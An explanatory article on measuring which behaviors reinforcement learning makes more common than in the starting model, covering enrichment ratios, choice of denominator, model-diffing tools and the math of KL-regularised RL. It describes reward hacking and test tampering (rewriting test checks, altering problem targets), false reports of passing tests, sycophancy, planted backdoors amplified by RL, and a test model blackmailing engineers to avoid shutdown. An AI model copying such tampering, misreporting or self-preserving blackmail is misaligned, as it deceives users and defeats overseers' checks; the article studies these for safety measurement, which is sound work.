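# Measuring which behaviors reinforcement learning enriches relative to the base model

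## Base models, reinforcement learning and the before-and-after question

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a stage of language-model training in which the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and an update makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score usually measures one thing, such as whether an answer is correct or code passes its tests, but the update changes other behavior too. After RL, a model may flatter or mislead its users more or less often than before, or cheat on tasks it used to attempt honestly. To find out which behaviors RL has enriched, researchers measure how often each one occurs before and after RL.

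Suppose a coding model trained with RL tampers with its tests in 3% of attempts. If the model it started from did so in 0.1% of attempts, tampering became thirty times as common during RL. If the starting model did so in 6%, RL halved the rate. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the starting model.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on coding problems whose tests contradict the task, so that a model can pass only by cheating. It cheated on 3% of them. They then gave it further RL in coding environments that left room for cheating, and the rate rose to 38%. Because they measured the rate before and after this training, they can attribute the rise to it. The original 3% remains unexplained. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-20b well beyond the base model before releasing it, and only a measurement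 from before that training could show whether it caused the 3%.

### From base model to starting checkpoint

A base model is a language model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Given a question, it continues the text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might well follow with "What is the capital of Germany?" and then the same question about Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

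Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the base model, which continues text, into one that answers requests. Developers collect requests paired with good responses, add markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and continue training the model to predict the next token on these examples. When asked for the capital of France, the model then answers "Paris". Because SFT works by imitation, the model tends to pick up the habits in the example responses, good or bad.

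Post-training is all training after pretraining, and it usually has several stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and an extension to longer documents. These three stages produce the base model. Post-training for the reasoning version consists of SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without an RL loop), then RL. A separate branch, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, applies RL directly to the base model.

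Ettinger and colleagues released this pipeline's intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so outsiders can measure the same behavior before and after each stage. This is impossible with most commercial models. The midtraining data deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning, so even a "base" model of this kind has seen a good deal of assistant-like text. Some behaviors that seem to come from post-training may already be present in it.

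### One round of reinforcement learning

RL begins from a saved model, the starting checkpoint, which may be the base model or one that has already gone through SFT. In each round, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and a grader gives each response a score, the reward. An update changes the model's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. The next round uses responses from the updated model, and a run repeats this for tens to thousands of rounds.

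SFT trains the model on text that someone else chose, while RL trains it on its own responses, each scored as a whole. Lambert describes one common form of RL as taking behaviors that work only occasionally in the base model and making them robust. The same process can also strengthen behaviors that nobody wants.

Forms of RL differ mainly in the grader. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers train a reward model to predict which response people would prefer, and that model scores responses during RL. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check scores them instead, such as an answer key for a mathematics problem or a test suite for a program. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant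 way to post-train reasoning models.

Grading against an answer key avoids one weakness of reward models, which can reward an answer for its persuasive style, but it checks little beyond whether the answer is correct. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists side effects that can accompany the gains in accuracy. Models may become less likely to decline to answer when they should, their confidence may match their accuracy less well, and they may drift from their instructions. Counting behaviors before and after training can detect these changes, which an accuracy score misses.

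The grader scores responses during training, and its scores change the model. The judge is a language model that researchers use afterwards to label responses, for instance as flattering or not, and its labels change only the study's results. One language model can do both jobs, but then a trick it misses earns reward in training and goes uncounted in the evaluation. Some studies need no judge. The contradictory coding problems above, for example, are built so that a solution can pass only by cheating.

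Most RLVR runs now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it, which compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines each response's "advantage" as its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of eight attempts at a programming task solves the problem, one rigs the tests and six fail, the test suite gives the first two a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each failure gets an advantage of −0.58, while the
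honest solution and the rigged one both get +1.73 and are reinforced equally. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal.

Many runs also subtract a KL penalty from the objective. The penalty grows as the model moves away from a reference model, normally the starting checkpoint, and a coefficient, β, sets its weight. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty because their runs grew longer and their rewards seemed less open to over-optimization. The penalty resists any large change in what the model writes, whether or not the reward targets that change, so a run without it has one less restraint on changes that the reward ignores.

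### Four behaviors

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean flattering users and agreeing with them against the evidence. For example, a user adds up a restaurant bill incorrectly and asks the model to verify the total, and the model confirms the wrong total. RL can produce sycophancy even when the reward doesn't target it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt included a suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. The researchers use the term "hitchhiker trait" for a behavior that changes because it correlates with what the reward does target.

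These studies need to define deception as a statement that leads someone to a false belief contradicted by the model's own reasoning or record of actions. For example, a coding assistant is deceptive if it reports that it ran the tests and they passed when the log shows no test run. An assistant that misremembers a date has only made a mistake. This distinction is hard to apply because it requires evidence of what information the model had and how it used it.

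Reward hacking means getting a high reward by a route the designers did not intend. Khursheed and colleagues describe a test prompt in which a model is asked for a thank-you note and told that the score will count phrases such as "grateful". A model that stuffs the note with such phrases scores well but writes a bad note. Reward hacking predates chatbots, and OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) used a boat-racing game to show how an RL agent can go wrong when its designers misspecify the reward.

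Test tampering is reward hacking in which a model makes the tests report success without solving the task. In the simplest case, the model rewrites the checking function in the test file so that it always returns "true". *Countdown-Code* (2026) found one model that did this in nearly all of its hacks, while another left the tests alone and changed the target number in the problem to one it could reach. Both methods produce a pass on an unsolved problem, but a labeler who looked only for edits to the test file would miss the second. Only the first model had gone through SFT before RL, and the paper interprets this as a sign that SFT affects how models cheat as well as how often. The first model was also larger, with 7 billion parameters to the second's 3 billion, so this interpretation needs some caution.

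One response can belong to several of these categories. For example, a model that rewrites the test file and then tells the user that the code works has hacked its reward, tampered with a test and deceived the user.

### Why the starting point decides the remedy

A finished model's score reflects both what pretraining produced and what post-training added or did not remove. Developers who want to lower the score need to know how much each stage contributed, as two investigations from 2026 illustrate.

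The first concerned blackmail in fictional scenarios that Anthropic built to test its models, where Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considered two main explanations: either misaligned rewards in post-training had accidentally encouraged the behavior, or it came from the pretrained model and post-training had not discouraged it enough. When the company ran a smaller version of its post-training on a smaller model, the rate of this kind of misbehavior fell slightly and then levelled off early. Rewards that taught the misbehavior should have raised the rate, so Anthropic now thinks it came largely from the pretrained model. Nearly all of the company's alignment training at the time used ordinary chat without tools, and it carried over poorly to scenarios in which the model acts on its own.

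*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account, splits the first possible cause into flawed rewards in the training meant to shape behavior and spillover from the training meant to raise capabilities. The small-scale run concentrated on alignment data, so it is better evidence against flawed rewards than against spillover. The remedies were still based on the diagnosis. In one experiment, further training the base model on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding tool definitions to the safety training also helped. These results don't prove where the behavior came from, since such stories might lower the rate whatever its origin, but searching for a faulty reward would probably not have helped.

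In the second case, the cause was a faulty reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Counts from live traffic are weak evidence by themselves, because users and their prompts change along with the model. OpenAI therefore compared outputs from RL training on the same tasks, with and without creature words such as "goblin", and found that the reward for the Nerdy personality favored these words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. OpenAI removed that reward and filtered the training data, whereas training on more stories about well-spoken AIs would have left the faulty reward in place.

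The goblin habit also makes it harder to separate what a model did before RL from what RL added. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause of the habit, and its SFT data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. A count of these words in its outputs at the end of SFT could already have shown the habit, even though it began with a reward in an earlier model's RL.

RL can reduce a bad behavior as well as increase it, which is another reason a finished model's score doesn't by itself show RL's effect. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, warn that RL can introduce reward hacking and deception, and then use RL to reduce both. They replaced 5% of a standard RL mixture with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations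 than a baseline trained with equal compute. The baseline was also trained with RL, so the comparison isolates the effect of that 5% but doesn't show whether either model hacks rewards more than the checkpoint both started from.

Comparing two finished models trained from the same base model has a similar limit. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates of 0.4–0.8% for DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training relied mainly on SFT, and 12–16% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model into RL. That is at least a fifteenfold difference on the same tasks. But neither model is an earlier version of the other, and their whole post-training differs, so the paper describes the result as a strong association rather than a clean test of RL.

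A cleaner test measures one model before and after a single RL run, but the result still depends on the starting checkpoint. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which studies how RL gives rise to hacking, uses Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct because they date from before RLVR became a routine part of post-training. Earlier RLVR could have hidden the hacking the researchers wanted to observe, or already introduced it. Both models had been instruction-tuned, however, so neither is a base model.

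## How enrichment is defined and calculated

Enrichment is the change in how often a behavior appears between two versions of a model. To calculate it, researchers fix the two models, a set of prompts, the sampling settings and a behavior category, which is a written definition that lets a labeler decide whether a response shows the behavior. The sampling settings include the system prompt, the available tools, the maximum response length and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Both models answer every prompt the same number of times, and each model's rate is the share of its responses that show the behavior. If p₀ is the rate before RL and p₁ the rate after, the enrichment ratio is p₁/p₀ and the rate difference is p₁ − p₀. A ratio below 1 means the behavior became rarer.

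A different set of prompts or a higher temperature can give a different ratio for the same two models. A statement like "RL made tampering fifteen times as common" is therefore about the particular prompts and settings used in the measurement.

### A term from biology

The word "enrichment" comes from deep mutational scanning, a type of experiment on proteins. *A statistical framework for analyzing deep mutational scanning data* (Rubin, Gelman and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. Biologists put a large library of protein variants into viruses, yeast or other cells and apply a selection, for instance by letting cells with a working variant outgrow the rest. They count each variant by sequencing DNA before and after. The first software for scoring these experiments, Enrich, took the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of a variant's frequency after selection to its frequency before, and called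 the result an enrichment ratio. This remains one of the most widely used scores in the field, according to *Variant scoring tools for deep mutational scanning* (Çubuk, Jin and colleagues, 2025).

Rubin and colleagues built a successor, Enrich2. Its score measures how much better or worse each variant did than the unmutated "wild-type" protein. Enrich2 adds ½ to every count because a count of zero would make the log ratio undefined. When biologists sample at three or more time points, the score is the slope of the log ratio over time.

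Researchers who study language models use "amplification" more often than "enrichment". *Select and Improve* (2026), for example, uses "strategy amplification" for a reasoning pattern that appears much more often after RL than before. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, use "enrichment" in a separate sense, for giving a model hints or partial solutions during training so that more of its attempts succeed. This sense refers to what developers do to the training samples, regardless of how the model's behavior changes.

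The biological comparison is imperfect because behavior categories can overlap, so the rates of two behaviors can rise together. In a scan, each molecule is one variant, so the frequencies add up to 100% and one variant's frequency can rise only if another's falls.

### Four measures of the same change

Suppose researchers collect 2,000 responses from a model before RL and 2,000 after. Test tampering appears in 4 responses before and 60 after, and sycophancy in 600 before and 900 after.

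| | Test tampering | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before and after | 0.2% → 3.0% | 30% → 45% |
| Enrichment ratio | 15 | 1.5 |
| Log ratio (base 2) | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Odds ratio | 15.4 | 1.9 |
| Rate difference | 2.8 points | 15 points |

Tampering increased far more than sycophancy when measured by the ratio, but sycophancy increased more than five times as much as tampering when measured by the rate difference. The ratio is suited to finding which behavior grew most relative to its starting level, and it can reveal a strong effect on a behavior that is still rare. The difference is suited to estimating how many more bad responses users will receive, which in 2,000 responses is 56 more cases of tampering and 300 more of sycophancy. Neither number measures how much harm each response does.

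Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) met the same problem in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, which looked for traces of chatbots in 14 million biomedical abstracts. In 2024 the word "delves" was 28 times as frequent as earlier trends predicted. "Potential" had a much smaller ratio, but it appeared in 4.5 percentage points more of the abstracts than expected. They used the ratio to pick out rare words and the difference to pick out common ones. They projected the expected frequencies from 2021 and 2022, whereas a study of RL can measure the starting checkpoint directly.

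The log ratio contains the same information as the ratio but is easier to add and average. In base 2, doubling scores +1 and halving scores −1, so a behavior that doubles and then halves averages zero. The average of the plain ratios, 2 and 0.5, is 1.25, which wrongly suggests a net rise.

Because no rate can exceed 100%, the ratio of a behavior's rate after RL to its base-model rate, p₀, can be at most 1/p₀. The maximum is 1.25 for a behavior that starts at 80%, about 3.3 for sycophancy that starts at 30%, and 500 for tampering that starts at 0.2%. A list sorted by ratio therefore tends to have behaviors that were rare in the base model at the top, partly because their maximum ratios are higher.

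The odds ratio has no such ceiling. The odds of a behavior are the number of responses with it divided by the number without it. For sycophancy, the odds go from 600:1,400 to 900:1,100, which gives an odds ratio of 1.9. For rare behaviors, the odds are almost equal to the rate, so tampering has an odds ratio of 15.4 and a ratio of rates of 15. The Enrich2 formula also becomes an odds ratio, apart from the added halves, if responses without the behavior take the place of the wild type. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the logarithm of the odds to forecast how behaviors will change during RL, with an equation inspired by population genetics. However, readers tend to mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of rates, and may think sycophancy in the example became 1.9 times as common when it became 1.5 times as common.

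Rubin and colleagues warn that small counts make ratios unstable. If the starting model had tampered twice instead of four times, the ratio would be 30. If it had tampered eight times, the ratio would be 7.5. The rate difference would differ only slightly between these two cases, at 2.9 and 2.6 percentage points.

The enrichment ratio is undefined if the behavior never appears in the samples taken before RL. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* gives an example, in which a small OLMo 2 model refused one harmful request in all 50,000 samples before RLVR and complied about once in 100 afterwards. Adding ½ to each count makes the ratio defined, but its value then depends on the sample size. At those rates, it would be about 1,000 with 50,000 samples from each model and 41 with 2,000 from each. It is better to publish the two counts than the adjusted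 ratio.

### Choosing the denominator

So far, the rate has meant the share of responses that show a behavior. This rate is harder to interpret when RL makes responses longer, because a longer response has more room for almost any behavior. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared a coding agent before and after RL on the same 100 software tasks, with three runs of each. After RL, the agent on average reasoned more, called more tools and corrected itself more often. But in 8 of 30 pairs of runs on the same task, it made fewer tool calls or produced a shorter record after RL.

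Suppose a coding agent edits the test file in 0.1% of its actions, both before and after RL, but RL raises the number of actions per task from 10 to 30. The share of tasks with at least one such edit rises from about 1% to about 3%. The enrichment ratio is therefore 3 per task and 1 per action. The people who receive the code get three times as many tampered tasks. RL caused that increase even though the per-action ratio is 1, because it made the agent take more actions.

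Some studies divide the count of a behavior by the length of the text. *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025) counted keywords for planning, rethinking and summarizing in several models' answers and divided by the total number of tokens. This works well for features that can recur throughout a text but poorly for acts that happen once. If a model tampers exactly once per task and RL triples the length of its responses, the rate per token falls by two-thirds even though the model still tampers in every task.

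Another possible denominator is the total number of labeled behaviors. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) began with a reasoning model that already backtracked in every response, so the fraction of responses with backtracking could not rise. It therefore tracked backtracking, verification and two other habits as shares of all the reasoning behaviors the judge found. These shares depend on one another. If a model verifies its work half as often and its other behaviors stay the same, the share of backtracking rises.

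For many safety questions, the best denominator is the number of opportunities for the behavior. A model can tamper with tests only when it can reach them. If it could reach them in only 500 of the 2,000 responses in the example, the tampering rates become 0.8% and 12%. The ratio is still 15, but the rate difference grows from 2.8 points to 11.2. Rate differences from two studies are hard to compare unless similar shares of their prompts gave the model an opportunity to tamper.

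RL can also change how many opportunities a model has to show a behavior. Suppose a model fails 400 of 1,000 coding tasks before RL and falsely reports success on 40 of them. After RL, it fails only 100 and falsely reports success on 20. The rate of false reports per task falls from 4% to 2%, but the rate per failure rises from 10% to 20%. Readers given only one of these rates would not know that the other had moved in the opposite direction.

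### The comparison as a procedure

1. Write the behavior category before reading the outputs, and decide the borderline cases. A definition of tampering should settle, for instance, whether changing the numbers in the problem counts.
2. Choose prompts that were in neither model's training data. Include ordinary requests as well as prompts that offer an opportunity for the behavior, and report the two groups separately.
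3. Use the same sampling settings for both models. The length limit needs to leave room for the longer responses after RL, or it may cut them off before the behavior appears.
4. Draw several responses per prompt from each model, shuffle them, and have one judge label them all without knowing which model wrote which.
5. Report the counts, both rates, a ratio and a rate difference, with confidence intervals.
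6. Run the same procedure on two batches from the starting checkpoint. The ratio should be close to 1. With a behavior as rare as 4 in 2,000, one batch could easily contain 2 cases and the other 6, a "threefold enrichment" with no training at all.
7. Repeat the count for other categories and for checkpoints saved during the run.

Using the same prompts for both models also lets researchers see on which prompts the behavior changed, which totals don't show. A rise in sycophancy from 600 responses to 900 could mean that 300 answers became sycophantic and none stopped being sycophantic, or that 700 became sycophantic and 400 stopped. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) recorded whether each of a list of skills appeared in an agent's work on each of 589 tasks, before and after RL, and found that RL added few skills that the SFT checkpoint had never displayed.

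Repeating the count over many categories and checkpoints produces a profile. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tracked four reasoning behaviors, including backtracking and verification, during RL on a range of base models. The trends differed across models. Two Qwen-2.5 models showed strong reasoning behaviors from the start and changed little, while Mistral-7B-v0.1 started low and remained there. A profile from one base model may therefore be a poor guide to how the same kind of training would change another.

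In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four instruction-tuned models on mathematics or programming, then measured a much wider range of behavior, using 15 metrics that covered areas such as refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking. The average absolute change in these metrics was 1.53 percentage points after RLVR and 4.96 after SFT. For each combination of model and metric, they tested whether the change was within 5 points of zero. After RLVR, 47 of the 60 combinations counted as equivalent to the starting model, 10 were inconclusive and 3 had shifted, compared with 18 that had shifted after SFT.

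This is good evidence that RLVR on mathematics and code can leave common behaviors mostly unchanged, at least with the KL penalty used in these runs. It is weaker evidence about rare behaviors. In the 2,000-response example, tampering rises by 2.8 points, which would count as "equivalent" under the 5-point test even though tampering becomes fifteen times as common. A profile in percentage points should therefore include ratios as well.

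Elcock and colleagues also measured intermediate checkpoints, and some behaviors that SFT had worsened early in training partly recovered later. Fitting a single slope to the checkpoints, as Enrich2 does with its time points, would hide this reversal. The Enrich2 method assumes roughly constant selection pressure, but the pressure may change during an RL run, so it is safer to plot the rates before summarizing them.

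### Searching for behaviors nobody listed

A profile covers only the behaviors someone thought to define. Model diffing looks for others by comparing two models and describing whatever differs. One family of methods compares the models' internal features, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that it can produce false positives. Fine-tuning may only change how a model represents an existing feature, which the method then identifies as new.

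Outputs alone can also reveal differences. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding patterns in pairs of models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the LLM-based method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and the language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis such as "Model A gives shorter answers". The other method runs the answers through a separate "reader" model and uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks the reader's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. It selects the features that are active much more often for one model's answers than for the other's, and a language model describes them.

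Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, using a judge that was not told which model each hypothesis favored. For each pair of answers, the judge picked the one that showed the behavior more strongly, or neither. A hypothesis's "frequency" is the share of pairs in which the judge picked an answer. Its "accuracy" is the share of those picks that went to the predicted model.

Earlier work had combined how often a behavior appears and how reliably it points to the right model into one score, the share of correct picks minus the share of incorrect ones. This score can't distinguish a rare but reliable difference from a common one that is only slightly better than chance. A behavior that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right model scores 0.1, as does one that appears in every pair and points to the right model 55% of the time. Kempf and colleagues also had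 language models rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was.

The two methods were about equal on frequency, accuracy and interest, but the LLM-based one gave more abstract descriptions. When a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the LLM-based method described them as tables, while the SAE-based method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, an enrichment ratio of about 20. This compared two releases, so it can't show whether RL caused the increase.

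In a second test, Kempf and colleagues used a Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The LLM-based hypothesis about it had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%, so a test with fewer prompts might have missed it. Only the LLM-based method detected that the answers had also become much shorter, from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

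Both methods failed to detect that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman. They instead detected that its answers were shorter and poorer. Kempf and colleagues later found that few of the prompts could have revealed the assumption, and that the model never stated it in the sample.

A diffing agent, a language model that looks for differences between two other models, can write its own prompts, which should help with this problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave such an agent at most ten rounds to find and check differences, with up to five samples per prompt from each model. They instructed it to assume that the models were identical until it had strong evidence otherwise, and ran it 50 times on each pair of models with different starting prompts. In one run, the agent reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide-helpline details when it refused requests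 about weapons or violence, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm.

The team then ran the agent on two copies of the same model, so any difference it reported had to be false. Such false findings were generally rare. The researchers also planted behaviors, such as avoiding the letter "e" whenever a prompt contained quotation marks. The agent was better at finding the behavior than at working out what triggered it. On subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, it nearly always did better than a similar agent that could see only one model. But it too missed the Gemma model's assumption about gender, even though it could choose its own prompts. The team attributes this miss to the model's many other, more noticeable changes. When a diffing tool reports no other changes, that is therefore only weak evidence that there are none.

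The team suggests using such agents to study the full effects of training in a particular RL environment. How often the behaviors they find occur would still need to be measured afterwards, because an agent keeps the prompts that bring out a difference, and the rate on those prompts will overstate the rate elsewhere. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) guards against this by splitting the prompts in two. One model proposes a difference from the first half, and another tests it on responses to the second half without being shown which model wrote each one.

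Some behaviors are too rare for any of these methods to come across. Goodfire's remedy is to exaggerate the difference between the two models. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Goodfire samples from altered logits:

logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)

A larger α moves the output further in the direction that training pushed it. In one test, Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about a troubled marriage. About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful under ordinary sampling, compared with 1 in 30 with amplification.

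In the OLMo 2 test, amplification also revealed compliance with a harmful request early in training. After 5% of the RLVR run, ordinary sampling still produced no compliance in 50,000 attempts, but the amplified model complied in 1 of 25. The test used a single, fairly mild request, for something hurtful to say about a birthday party, and some answers the judge labeled harmful were merely rude.

Related methods use the same signal differently. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses shifts in the logits to identify what a model was fine-tuned on, even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* amplifies logit differences to expose behaviors that researchers had planted in 56 test models. Its method can replace the original model with a safety-prompted reference, which is useful for an audit but doesn't show how the model behaved before training.

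Goodfire warns that amplification detects behaviors but does not measure how common they are. The amplified rate of 1 in 25 was four times the OLMo model's rate under ordinary sampling at the end of training. An enrichment ratio has to come from ordinary samples of both models, even if it takes tens of thousands of samples to find a few cases.

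## How reward changes the frequency of a behavior

An RL update acts on whole responses, so a behavior becomes more common when the responses that contain it earn more reward than the model's other responses, even if the behavior didn't contribute to that reward. The size of the change depends heavily on how often the starting model already succeeded without the behavior. A formula gives the exact change for an idealized run that continues until it reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and the KL penalty.

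### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of writing response y, and let r(y) be the reward for that response. Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that maximize the average, over responses drawn from π, of

r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first part is the reward. The second part, averaged over responses, is the KL penalty with its weight β. The best possible π is

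π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over responses sampled from the starting model. At the optimum, each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by Z so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

The proof is short. Taking the logarithm of the formula and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

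β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

Training can't change the first term, which depends only on the reward and the starting model. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is largest when π equals π*.

The enrichment of a behavior category C follows by adding up the new probabilities of all the responses in C and dividing by the sum of their old ones:

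enrichment of C = (mean of exp(r/β) over the starting model's responses in C) / (mean of exp(r/β) over all its responses)

With a pass/fail grader that gives 1 or 0, this depends on two pass rates. If a share s of all the starting model's responses pass, and a share s_C of its responses in C pass, then

enrichment of C = [1 + s_C · (exp(1/β) − 1)] / [1 + s · (exp(1/β) − 1)]

As β goes to zero, the penalty disappears and the enrichment approaches s_C/s. If responses with the behavior always pass, this limit is 1/s, where s is the starting model's overall success rate.

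### Why tampering grows most on hard tasks

Suppose the starting model tampers with the tests in 1% of its responses to a coding prompt, and that tampering always passes. On an easy prompt, where 40% of honest attempts also pass, the overall pass rate is 40.6%. On a hard prompt, where only 1% of honest attempts pass, it is 1.99%.

| β | Enrichment of tampering, easy prompt | Enrichment of tampering, hard prompt |
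|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 37.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 50.1 |
| approaching 0 | 2.5 | 50.3 |

The same grader raises tampering from the same initial rate to about 2.5% on the easy prompt and about 50% on the hard one. This difference grows as the penalty weakens. Under a strong penalty (β = 1), the final rate is 1.6 times the initial rate on the easy prompt and 2.6 times on the hard one.

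In the limit, the optimal policy produces no failing responses and keeps the passing ones in their original proportions. Tampering made up half of the passing responses to the hard prompt before RL, and still does afterwards. The grader rewards tampering and honest work equally, and both become fifty times as common on that prompt because RL removes the failures, which were 98% of the model's original responses.

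This suggests that we can predict the effect of a run with little compute by sampling the starting model, keeping the responses that pass, and counting how often the behavior appears among them. The method works equally well for behaviors that don't affect the grade. Suppose a model passes 40% of the time, and it boasts about its own thoroughness in half of its passing responses and a quarter of its failing ones, so that 35% of all its responses contain boasting. If RL removes the failures and changes nothing else, that share rises to 50%, even though the grader ignores boasting.

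A study's overall ratio depends on how many hard prompts it includes. In a set of 900 prompts like the easy one and 100 like the hard one, tampering would rise from 1% to about 7.2%, a ratio of about 7.2, and the hard prompts would account for more than two-thirds of the cases after training. With only easy prompts, the same model and training would give a ratio of 2.5.

RL can increase a behavior's frequency by a very large factor. In one experiment in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026), RL raised the frequency of a planted habit, calling an attacker's answer tool, from at most 0.2% to 40–98%. Calling the tool earned more reward than the model's own attempts.

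### Where training departs from the optimum

Many runs have no KL penalty, and without one the objective no longer has a single best solution. On the hard prompt, a model that always tampers and a model that always solves the problem honestly both earn the maximum reward. The run can approach either one, depending on the updates made during training.

There is some reason to expect it to end up near the limit in the table. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal) compared RL with SFT on language and robotic models and found that RL on a model's own responses tends towards solutions close to the starting model in KL divergence, while SFT could end up arbitrarily far away. On a single prompt, the closest model that always passes keeps the starting model's passing responses in their old proportions, which is the limit as β goes to zero. But this tendency applies to the distribution as a whole,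 and the frequency of a behavior that makes up 1% of responses can change a lot without changing the total divergence much.

The update rule can favor responses that are already common. In the simplest policy-gradient method, applied to a table with one adjustable logit per response, each sample of a rewarded response raises that response's logit. If an honest solution and a tampering one earn the same reward but the model samples the honest one forty times as often, the honest one's logit rises about forty times as fast at first, and its lead grows. The tampering rate on the easy prompt would then end below 2.5%. On a task where cheating is the more common way to pass, the same effect would push cheating above the predicted rate.

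Which behavior gets reinforced also depends on chance in sampling. With eight responses per group, all eight fail on the hard prompt about 85% of the time, and GRPO then gets no learning signal from it. When exactly one passes, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, more than twice the +1.29 that each pass gets when three of the eight succeed. So the hard prompt gives infrequent but strong signals, and about half of its first successes will be tampering. A model that happens to produce two or three tampering solutions early will produce more of them in later rounds, and those will be reinforced too.

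A before-and-after comparison that uses a single training run can't separate the effect of the reward from chance differences between runs. The only direct check is to repeat the training with different random seeds. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO 60 times, half of them with one wording of the reward question and half with another. All runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the finished models differed widely: some claimed humanlike feelings, one wrote hyphenated word salad, and another had learned to announce that its own answer deserved full marks. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project. The model chose its own reward, a number from 0 to 9 with no criteria, so these runs were much less constrained than runs with an answer key would be.

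The largest departure is probably that a language model doesn't store a separate probability for each response. All its responses depend on the same parameters, so an update that raises the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others, including responses to prompts outside the batch. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for this, in which the change in a response's probability is proportional to its current probability times a term that works like fitness in evolution. That term adds up the rewards and advantages of the other responses the model might write, each weighted by how strongly an update on it carries over to the response in question. The equation also has noise terms for the choice of prompts and the sampling within a batch.

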